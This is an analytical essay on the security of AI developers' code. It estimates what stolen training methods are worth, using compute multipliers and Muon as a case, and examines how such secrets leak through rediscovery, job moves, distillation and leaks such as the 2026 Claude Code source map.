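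Attackers can partly make up for missing information by spending more. In the kernel test, GPT-6 Sol found 22 new flaws in the middle third of its budget and 43 in the last third, so it was not close to running out of flaws to find. An attacker may need only one serious flaw. If hiding the function names had removed 37% of every agent's finds in that test, dozens would still have been left. For software that anyone can buy or download, secrecy therefore probably causes only a limited delay, and a shorter one as models improve.

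The delay is probably longer for code that runs only on a company's own servers, like much of Azure, because outsiders can only send it requests and study the replies. None of the experiments on Windows programs tested a model under these conditions.

### When the claim holds

Whether stolen source code makes break-ins much easier depends mostly on whether the company removed working credentials from the code, its version history and the documents stored with it before the theft. LastPass changed the credentials that were stored in readable form after its first intrusion, but this did not prevent a second one.

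An AI developer needs to store its records of unfixed flaws separately from its source code and give far fewer people access to them, since few engineers need all of them. If the records leak anyway, the developer has to fix every flaw in them on the schedule it uses for publicly known flaws.

The company also has to search the code with models about as strong as those its attackers can get, and repeat the search when better ones come out. In 2026, an agent may be able to find in one night a flaw that was too obscure for anyone to find in 2024. Finding the flaw first helps only if the fix reaches users quickly. A company that runs its own servers is better off here than Microsoft was in 2004 or F5 in 2025, because it can install the fix itself instead of waiting for millions of customers to do so.

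Some code works only while opponents don't know what is in it. A fraud filter that blocks the eleventh attempt in an hour is much less useful against someone who knows to stop at ten. The Government Digital Service tells departments to keep security thresholds out of public repositories if publishing them would make a system much easier to exploit. A company can change its thresholds after a theft, much as it can change Kerckhoffs's keys, provided it notices the theft and the new values work as well as the old.

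When code runs only on the developer's servers, the usefulness of a stolen copy to an attacker depends partly on who can send input to the code. Anyone with an account can send requests to an AI developer's serving software and safeguards, so a thief who finds a flaw in a stolen copy may be able to exploit it from outside immediately. Training code normally takes no requests from the public, so an attacker would usually need to be inside the network already, or to plant something harmful in the data the code reads, to exploit a flaw in it.

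## How much can a few lines of training code be worth?

Training code rarely helps anyone break in, but it may teach a rival how to train a better model. Two people who have worked inside AI companies say such lessons are very valuable.

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, that the AI industry had "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the transcript in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding. In that answer he didn't name such a secret or explain the figure. He may have meant that a method cost $100 million to find, that using it saves $100 million, or only that it is worth a lot.

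Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicting that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would "matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster". He reasoned that American companies would be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their methods secret, and that better methods make training about 3.2 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a two-year lead is worth about ten times the computing power, and a four-year lead about a hundred times. He also expected developers to run out of text to train on, after which a bigger cluster would not help a company that lacked the new methods.

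Both men had something to gain. Amodei made his remark while asking the US government to, among other things, keep controls on chip exports and help AI companies defend themselves against espionage. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would otherwise pay for its own defense. Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, so he stood to benefit if investors came to share his expectations. But unlike most of their critics, people in their position have seen the code.

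Amodei was estimating the value of one method, while Aschenbrenner was estimating the value of everything a leading company learns in two to four years. The whole collection could be worth a fortune even if a single method is worth only a little.

### What one method saves

A method's compute multiplier, *m*, is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed for a given performance. With *m* = 1.25, a developer needs 1/1.25, or 80%, of the former computation. Suppose that a training run costs *C* without the method and that cost is proportional to computation. With the method, the run costs *C*/*m*, so the saving is

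*S* = *C* − *C*/*m* = *C*(1 − 1/*m*)

A method that saves $100 million on a $1 billion run cuts the cost by a tenth, so *m* = 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The same method saves about $5 million on a $50 million run.

| Cost of the run | *m* = 1.01 | *m* = 1.11 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $99 million | $500 million |
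| $10 billion | $99 million | $991 million | $5 billion |

Amodei's figure therefore depends as much on the training budget as on how good the method is. He said in the same talk that the industry was getting to models that cost $10 billion to train. At that price, a secret that cuts the cost by 1% is worth $100 million, and a company with a large research staff almost certainly finds many improvements of that size.

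The value of the table's methods to a thief also depends on the thief's budget, not the victim's. A rival that spends $50 million on a run gains $5 million from a method that saves its inventor $99 million. The copying doesn't raise the inventor's own computing bill, but the inventor loses part of its lead, which is better measured in time.

If the whole field's efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, then the time it takes to improve by a factor *m* is

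*t* = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put *g* at about 3. That gives ln(1.11)/ln(3) = 0.095 years, or five weeks. Amodei told CFR that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls about fourfold a year. Using that rate instead gives four weeks.

So the same few lines of code can be worth $100 million or, measured in time, five weeks. The dollar figure will keep growing as long as budgets do, even if methods get no better. The figure in weeks doesn't depend on anyone's budget, and it's less alarming, since a company that loses one such method loses about a month. Losing ten would be more serious, because if their effects multiplied, the combined factor would be 2.8, or nearly a year.

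### What the sum leaves out

The formula covers a single run, but a developer can use a good method in every run until something better replaces it. The thief's total gain is what it saves on all the runs it makes before it would have got the method some other way, so the gain depends on the method's shelf life. Runs that produce finished models are also only part of a developer's spending. Amodei said that DeepSeek, like Anthropic, had spent billions on research and engineering around a model whose training cost a few million. A method that also works in small experiments would reduce that larger cost.

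In practice, a developer usually spends the savings on training a better model for the same total cost, as if its budget had grown from *C* to *mC*. Amodei estimated that spending on models rises about tenfold a year even as the cost of a given level of capability falls.

The sum also leaves out the cost of finding the method. Most ideas fail, and some fail only after expensive tests. Magic, which builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones. Testing an idea properly may therefore require a big run. A line of code in a frontier developer's main training program has probably passed such tests, so a thief learns that the idea works at full scale and can skip the ideas that didn't. For a well-known idea, this information may be worth more than the line itself.

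Some useful methods don't reduce the amount of computation. DeepSeek's cap of 10 was valuable mostly because it prevented jumps in the loss. If such a fix lowers the chance of losing an entire $1 billion run by ten percentage points, it is also worth $100 million on average. Other methods let the chips finish the same number of calculations sooner, or let a developer train a model it couldn't have trained before.

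The biggest omission is new abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before any post-training. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Someone who calculated *m* from pre-training loss would get a multiplier of 1 for the methods behind o3 and conclude that they were worth nothing. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, though reasoning models also cost much more to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback as a similar case. A rival that learned the method before it was published could have made all its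 later models more useful.

These omissions mostly make the formula's estimate too low. But two methods often fix the same weakness, so a thief who already has one gains less from the other, which makes the estimate too high.

### How fast methods improve

The figure of five weeks depends on *g*, the yearly improvement of the whole field, and its usual value comes from a single study. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 test results of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model that attributed part of the improvement to bigger models and more data, and the rest to better methods. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. Over that range,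 a method with *m* = 1.11 is worth three to nine weeks.

Ho and colleagues didn't observe the methods directly. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers usually count any improvement that added computation doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, much as economists estimate productivity. If they misjudge the effect of computation, their estimate of the methods will be wrong too.

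In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which innovations produced the total gain of about 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had found. They reverted the components of a small transformer to older versions, one at a time, and measured how much computation the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes had a multiplier below 1.5, and a handful had one near or above 2. A method with *m* = 1.11 is therefore not unusual, which supports Amodei's claim for anyone with a billion-dollar budget.

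Together, the changes gave a multiplier of only 7.9, while the product of their separate multipliers was 21.7. By the formula for *t*, the total is worth 1.9 years of progress instead of 2.8. My earlier example of ten methods that add up to nearly a year is an upper estimate for the same reason.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of increasing size to see whether the gains depend on scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When they extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better way of dividing computation between model size and training data contributed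 a factor of 3.7. Together, the two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million weights and frontier models have many billions. A small error in the LSTM's trend would change the factor of 352 a lot. But when they varied the difference between the two trends by 25%, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain.

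The factor of 3.7 is the best published example of what Amodei described. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers with growing budgets to put most of the extra computation into bigger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of data should grow in equal proportion. The correction fits in one sentence and would change two numbers in a configuration file. With *m* = 3.7, it would save $730 million on a $1 billion run and be worth 14 months of progress. The estimate assumes that developers had followed the older advice, and nobody knows how many did. DeepMind also published the finding, so other developers could use it without stealing it.

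If gains grow with scale, then *m* depends on *C*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented figures in which a method has a multiplier of 1.1 in one run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. It would save 9% of the smaller budget and 75% of the larger one. A well-funded thief would thus gain from both a bigger budget and a bigger multiplier. Such a method could also look useless in small experiments, in which case only a company with a large cluster would discover its value.

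The multiplier also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger modern models can seem to improve by 63% a year relative to the LSTM and not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. For a theft, the right baseline is whatever the thief already uses, so a rival with a good transformer gains nothing from the factor of 352.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) picked a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ calculations, newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and newer model recipes by a factor of 3.7. That budget is about a thousandth of what Gundlach and colleagues assumed for 2023, so the balance may differ at the frontier.

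The newer datasets came from broader collections of web pages as well as better filtering, and only the filtering is in the code. Still, the result suggests that a thief who took the architecture and the optimizer but left the data filters could miss much of the value. It also changes the conversion into time, because a given method is worth more time in a field that moves more slowly. Model recipes that improve 3.7-fold in six years improve by only 24% a year, so a method with *m* = 1.11 is worth almost six months.

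These studies measure published methods, so none of them directly supports Aschenbrenner's claim. In them, methods improve at roughly the pace he assumed, or somewhat slower. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training computation has grown about fivefold a year, while the gain from better methods has been threefold a year, so bigger clusters have so far contributed more. To be worth a cluster 10 to 100 times larger, a company's secrets would have to keep it two to four years ahead, with hardly any of them leaking or being discovered independently.

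### Muon, an optimizer in about ten lines

The core of the training method Muon is short, and the saving it brings has been measured. Keller Jordan and colleagues published it with its code in *Muon* (2024). It had already set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and the website 4o4-ai singles it out as a breakthrough among the early records.

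The standard optimizer, AdamW, works out a separate step size for every weight in the model. Muon instead treats a whole grid of weights, a matrix, as one object. It keeps a running average of the recent changes that the training data call for, which is also a matrix, and divides it by its overall size to get *X*. Then it repeats one calculation five times, where *X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns swapped:

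*A* = *XX*ᵀ

*X* → 3.4445*X* − 4.7750*AX* + 2.0315*A*²*X*

Finally, it multiplies *X* by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights.

The calculation, which takes about ten lines of code, evens out the update. A matrix of changes pushes the weights in several independent directions, some much more strongly than others. Each pass keeps the directions the same and replaces a strength *s* with 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵. A weak direction with a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one pass and 0.99 after two, and then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1. The model can therefore learn from patterns that a few strong directions would otherwise obscure.

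The size of the saving is less clear. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tested Muon on larger models in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025). It first had to add a term that keeps the weights small and adjust the step size for matrices of different shapes. With these changes, Muon matched AdamW using about 52% of the computation, so *m* was about 1.9. But in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned AdamW more carefully before comparing it with Muon and similar optimizers. They found that the advantage of these optimizers shrank from a factor of 1.4 for models with 100 million weights to 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion.

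On a $1 billion run, a multiplier of 1.9 saves about $480 million and one of 1.1 saves $91 million. In time, the first is worth seven months and the second four and a half weeks. Even at the lower figure, about ten lines of code are worth close to Amodei's $100 million. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to take the lower figure seriously. Researchers long believed that SGD, an older and simpler optimizer, was much worse for training transformers than Adam, AdamW's predecessor, until a 2025 study found the right settings and nearly closed the gap. Some of a newer method's apparent advantage may therefore come from better tuning.

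Neither test reached the size of a frontier model, so a developer that has compared Muon with a well-tuned AdamW at full scale knows something the public doesn't. Muon's code itself is worth nothing to a thief now, since anyone can download and use it for free.

### Do developers have methods that nobody has published?

Muon shows that a few lines can be worth a great deal, but not that AI companies are keeping similar methods secret. Outsiders got some indirect evidence on this in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pre-training loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admitted that the numbers would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety standards mattered more.

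The measure he used, log-perplexity, is low when a model gives high probabilities to the text that comes next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

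In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on text from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

More computation alone would normally make the curve flatten. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, ten times the computation removed only about 19% of the avoidable part of the loss, and the next tenfold increase removed 19% of what was left, so each step takes more computation and reduces the loss by less. For the curve to become steeper, OpenAI must have increased its computation much faster than before, improved its data or its methods, or done some of each.

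LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. This explanation requires no sudden burst of discovery. It also fits the history in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

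This explanation casts doubt on the idea that research suddenly sped up, but it fits well with the idea that OpenAI has valuable unpublished methods. Two years of accumulated research would be valuable to anyone who stole the repository containing it. The loss record can't show how much of the improvement came from that research and how much from bigger runs, because it doesn't include the amount of computation behind each score, which the formula for *m* requires.

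There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz mentions concerns that the curve's shape is an artifact, which he thinks unlikely, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Broader measures of capability show no matching break. METR hypothesized in December that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), so it can't reveal secrets like those that produced o3.

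Magic's results come closer to isolating the effect of the methods, because the company compares the computation that different recipes need to reach the same loss. Its model matched the base version of DeepSeek's larger V4 model with about a fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of about $0.5 million. Magic then spent about $4 million on a model that, by its estimate, would have cost over $100 million with DeepSeek's recipe. The reduction in computation ranged from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to math problems. Magic has an interest in reporting impressive numbers, and it chose its training data to favor coding and AI research over subjects such as local news. It compared itself only with models whose weights are public, so closed developers may already know some of its methods.

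By these figures, Magic's recipe is worth almost $100 million on a single modest run. The company credits tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data rather than a single trick. If thirty equal changes multiplied to a factor of 50, each would contribute a factor of about 1.14. A rival would gain about six weeks from overhearing one change, but could get all thirty by copying the repository.

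## How long does a training secret last, and how does it get out?

Restricting access to the repository would stop a rival from copying all thirty changes at once, but the rival might still learn some of them. Its own researchers may find them, the inventor may publish them, or someone who knows them may change jobs. The value of restricting access therefore depends on how long each insight stays both useful and unknown to rivals.

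### Rivals find it themselves

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but did not publish the details, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published R1's training method.

R1 was not quite as good. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put it 12.1 points behind on a set of benchmarks scored so that the period's best result is 100. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. But the four months matter more for secrecy, because by January DeepSeek had a working method and anyone could read about it.

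DeepSeek had some help from public clues. As Cloutier and colleagues point out, OpenAI had already published research on rewarding a model for its reasoning process, and by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing work on giving models more computation when they answer. Rivals were probably well into the same problem when o1 came out, and the release showed them it could be solved. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has done something, others believe they can do it too and put real effort into it.

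Epoch AI's other example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

Both were breakthroughs that the whole field noticed. A small improvement to an optimizer doesn't attract that attention, so rivals don't know to look for it. But plenty of people work on optimizers and may find the same improvement by accident. Nobody has a good estimate of how often this happens, because a company that rediscovers a competitor's secret usually can't tell that it has done so.

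### Developers publish it

Google published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published its correction on model size and training data in 2022. The leading developers have since become more guarded. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategic. A company with such a policy doesn't need to protect the methods in those papers for much longer than six months.

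However, a developer controls only its own papers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and universities publish much of what they learn, so a method that OpenAI keeps secret becomes public once one of them discovers and publishes it. After DeepSeek published R1, for example, a thief had much less reason to steal the training code for OpenAI's o1.

### People carry it out

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, so a researcher can move directly from one lab to another. Trade secret law still forbids taking documents or using the old employer's secrets, but it is hard to distinguish those secrets from ordinary experience. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not realize that something they know is proprietary.

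Epoch AI also lists job moves and gossip as ways that methods spread. People move in both directions, but the richest companies attract them with higher pay. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there. Job moves therefore probably spread secrets faster among American frontier developers than from them to China.

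For the RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, half at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half remotely. The experts rated how feasible various attacks would be for five kinds of attacker, from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state agency with years to spend and up to $1 billion. The study's final list has 44 methods of attack.

The workshop participants consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence. This includes bribery, extortion, seduction, planting a job candidate, and elicitation, which means steering a friendly conversation to draw out information. They were especially worried about employees accidentally revealing secrets in casual chats or conference talks.

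It's hard to tell how much higher the experts rated human routes than technical ones, because the appendix the study cites for the full scores covers compartments instead. The experts also rated some technical routes highly, and thought that even the amateur could exploit exposed credentials, badly configured systems or tampered open-source software. The panel's makeup may also have affected the result, since three of the experts specialized in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research.

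Still, the ranking makes sense for something so small. Nobody can memorize 1.6 trillion weights, but an algorithmic secret can be "just a couple lines of code", as Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centers. Participants in the RAND workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer's could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Spying methods that are far too slow for stealing weights would also be fast enough to pick up a short secret, such as a learning rate. In 2014, for example, MIT researchers recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects such as a bag of chips, which vibrated slightly as someone talked nearby.

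People also write down what they know. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which broke the story in July 2024, reported that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, and believed that the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. It's not publicly known how useful the details were. Restricting access to the code repository would not have protected them, or the internal documents that Linwei Ding took from Google.

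Internal AI tools can also cause this kind of leak. If a company lets a coding assistant search all its code and documents, the assistant may repeat a restricted method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that security staff at frontier developers were increasingly worried about this.

### What customers can learn from a model

A developer that sells access to a model also lets its rivals study it. How much they can learn about an insight depends on what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its observability. Anyone who used o1 could tell that it reasoned before answering, and response times can hint at a model's architecture. But a trick that only makes training steadier, such as DeepSeek's cap of 10, may leave no recognizable trace in the model's answers.

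Repeatedly querying a model can reveal more. Researchers have used ordinary paid access to recover one of the internal matrices of some OpenAI models. But the experts RAND consulted for its earlier study of model weights disagreed widely about how far such attacks could go. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google has alleged that one actor prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to work out what makes it so capable.

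Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is a more direct way to benefit. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The advisory describes millions of requests that extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams and switched to another route when a developer blocked them. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations before the advisory came out, according to TechRadar.

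In the advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Epoch AI dates the release of three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to August and September 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after the first version of R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, one of which appeared in December 2025. The list also omits o1, the model whose abilities R1 reproduced. DeepSeek may well have trained on American models' answers, but this list is poor evidence that it got R1's reasoning that way, so R1 still looks mostly like a case of rediscovery.

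As for what distillation achieves, the best public figures come from DeepSeek's own experiments, in which it used R1 to train smaller models made by Alibaba. Epoch AI reports these scores:

| Model | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion weights | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion weights | 83.9% | 33.8% |

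The smallest model kept most of R1's skill in mathematics but scored only about half as well in science. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can make up for a severalfold disadvantage in computing power across a broad range of abilities, but probably not a tenfold one. The US State Department similarly wrote, in a cable quoted by GMA Network, that distilled models seem comparable on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system".

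Distillation gives a rival some of the abilities that a training method produced, but it doesn't reveal the method, so the rival still can't use the method to train a stronger model. The secret survives but is worth less, because the rival needs it less. An enclave for code can't prevent distillation. The agencies recommend watching for suspicious accounts, subtly altering the answers those accounts receive, and sharing information with other companies.

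### What the open models' lag can tell us

One rough guide to how long training secrets last is the time open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. The latest overall estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from May 2026, is that this lag has averaged four months since January. Epoch's estimate in October 2025 was about three months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months in October 2026. On its own cybersecurity tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for an open model released in June 2026, down from six to ten months for earlier ones.

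Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took 4.8 and 6 months to overtake the closed models that led when AI agents became reliable in late 2025. Moonshot's open Kimi K3 scored higher on their benchmarks than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble the public tests.

The lag measures whole models, though, and a rival can match a model through distillation, a different method or better data without learning how its developer made it. In that case the secret lasts longer than the lag. A rival can also know the method and still trail because it lacks chips. Even a rival with perfect knowledge on release day would have to train a new model, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months, or most of a four-month lag.

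Measuring the lag from a model's release also understates how long its methods stayed secret, because the developer was using them before then. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate a delay of about 114 days for the model behind Fable 5. If a rival catches up with that model four months after its release, the methods have been in use for almost eight months, plus however long the training took. Finally, the lag of open models doesn't show when other closed developers found the method, and they may have done so long before and kept quiet. The lag makes a shelf life of several months plausible for the visible abilities of a new model, but a particular line of code could stay secret for two weeks or five years.

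### How much time does a locked repository buy?

Suppose that code theft, other leaks and rediscovery happen at random, at average rates of *a*, *b* and *c* times a year, and that the secret is lost the first time any of them happens. "Other leaks" covers everything from party talk to the company's own papers. If the rates are constant and independent, the chance that a method is still secret after *t* years is e^(−(*a*+*b*+*c*)*t*), and the expected time until it gets out is

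*T* = 1/(*a* + *b* + *c*)

Nobody has measured these rates, so the numbers below are illustrative. If *a* = 0.2, which means one theft of the code every five years on average, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 1.0, the method stays secret for 1/1.7 years, or about seven months. A perfect enclave that reduced *a* to zero would extend this by about one month, to 1/1.5 years, or eight months.

If the risk of theft stays the same but *b* and *c* are 0.1 each, the method stays secret for 1/0.4 = 2.5 years without the enclave and 1/0.2 = 5 years with it, so the enclave adds 2.5 years. Without the enclave, code theft would be the first way out half the time, compared with only 12% of the time in the first case.

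A company should therefore look at how else a method could escape before it spends money on locking up the code. In the first case, halving the other leaks would add 1.2 months, slightly more than eliminating code theft would. An enclave that also cuts the number of people who know the method can reduce both risks. Eliminating code theft and halving the other leaks would add two and a half months. The company can do little about *c*, which depends on its rivals, except avoid giving them hints.

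The formula covers only secrecy, but a method can also become obsolete. Suppose something better replaces methods like this one at a rate of 0.5 a year. In the second case, the expected shelf life is then 1.1 years without the enclave and 1.4 years with it, so the enclave adds less than four months instead of 30. Since training methods improve quickly, the five-year figure is probably unrealistic for most of them.

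Real rates also change over time, and rediscovery becomes much more likely once a release shows that something works, as happened with o1. The formula treats all losses alike, including a theft by someone who keeps quiet, which gives the method to one rival, and a paper, which gives it to all of them. Even one extra month of secrecy may be worth paying for if the repository holds many methods and the company spends billions on training.

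### Who could use it

Some leaks do little harm because the recipient can't use what they learn. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) examines the closely related question of who benefits when training becomes more efficient. More organizations can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), but everyone who already has chips can also get more out of them (the performance effect). The companies with the most computing power therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread.

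A stolen method likewise helps a thief with few chips catch up with last year's models, while the inventor uses the same method on a far larger cluster. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) combined. Copying a method can't close a gap that size if both sides use it. The danger is greater when the recipient has about as much computing power as the inventor, because the method may have been the inventor's main advantage.

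Other methods need much less computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that this is often true of applying insights about post-training and inference. A small team that could never train a frontier model could use a stolen fine-tuning method or harness design to improve an open model downloaded for free.

Reasoning models fall somewhere in between. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. If so, a company with far less computing power than OpenAI could still make good use of one of the most valuable insights of 2024.

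### Will AI agents find it sooner?

AI agents can now do much of the work of reading papers, writing training code and running experiments, so a rival can test many more guesses about what a competitor did. This should raise the rate of rediscovery. If *c* doubled to 2.0 in the first example, the method would stay secret for less than four and a half months, and a perfect enclave would add only 11 days.

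A cybersecurity experiment by Epoch AI shows how well agents can work from a hint. The open model GLM-5.3 got security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It worked out what the fixes were for and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. An agent that reads a rival's vague announcement about a new training method faces a somewhat similar task.

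But an agent can check in moments whether an attack on a browser works, while a training method may need an expensive run before anyone knows whether it helps a big model. Epoch AI reports that AI labs already spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and agents that suggest more ideas don't supply more chips to test them. Agents will therefore probably shorten the life of secrets that show a benefit in small models, such as a better optimizer, much more than that of secrets that help only at scale.

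The leading companies can also run more and better agents than their rivals. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. If research speeds up everywhere, secrets will last fewer months, but the inventor will get further ahead in each of those months. It's unclear which effect will be larger.

### What talk leaves out

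A defender of enclaves could reply that gossip and rediscovery usually convey an idea, while the code shows exactly how to make it work. Moonshot, for example, had to modify even the published Muon method before it worked well on larger models. Someone who had only heard at a conference that a rival "evens out its updates" would have had much more left to do. They also wouldn't have learned which variants had failed, knowledge that the experts in the RAND study considered part of an insight's value.

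Evidence from companies that are trying to catch up supports this reply. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. They would hardly do this if they could learn everything they needed from papers, gossip and new hires. Some of these experiments are surely attempts to find something new, so the figures don't show how much computing power a stolen repository would save.

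A method's central idea and its complete recipe can therefore stay secret for different lengths of time. The first set of invented rates might fit the central idea, which employees can explain in conversation and rivals are probably close to finding. The second might fit the recipe, which has hundreds of settings that nobody remembers and no competitor would reproduce exactly. But the recipe may also go out of date sooner, because many of its settings suit one architecture and model size.

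This weakens the "few lines of code" argument for an enclave. A secret that short may be worth $100 million, but anyone who has read it can remember it, so locking the repository does little to protect it unless very few people know it. Locking the repository does more to protect a long recipe, because a thief would have to copy it from a machine.

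## What happened when AI developers' code got out?

Some AI developers have lost control of their code, and others have given code away. These cases cannot supply real rates for the formula above, but they help show what outsiders get from different kinds of code and how much the owner is harmed. The most thoroughly reported case involves a harness.

### The Claude Code leak

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of its coding agent, Claude Code, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Customers normally get a compressed version of the program that is hard to read. This release also included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program to the code the programmers wrote. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the file pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. VentureBeat (2026)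 reported that the code ran to about 512,000 lines.

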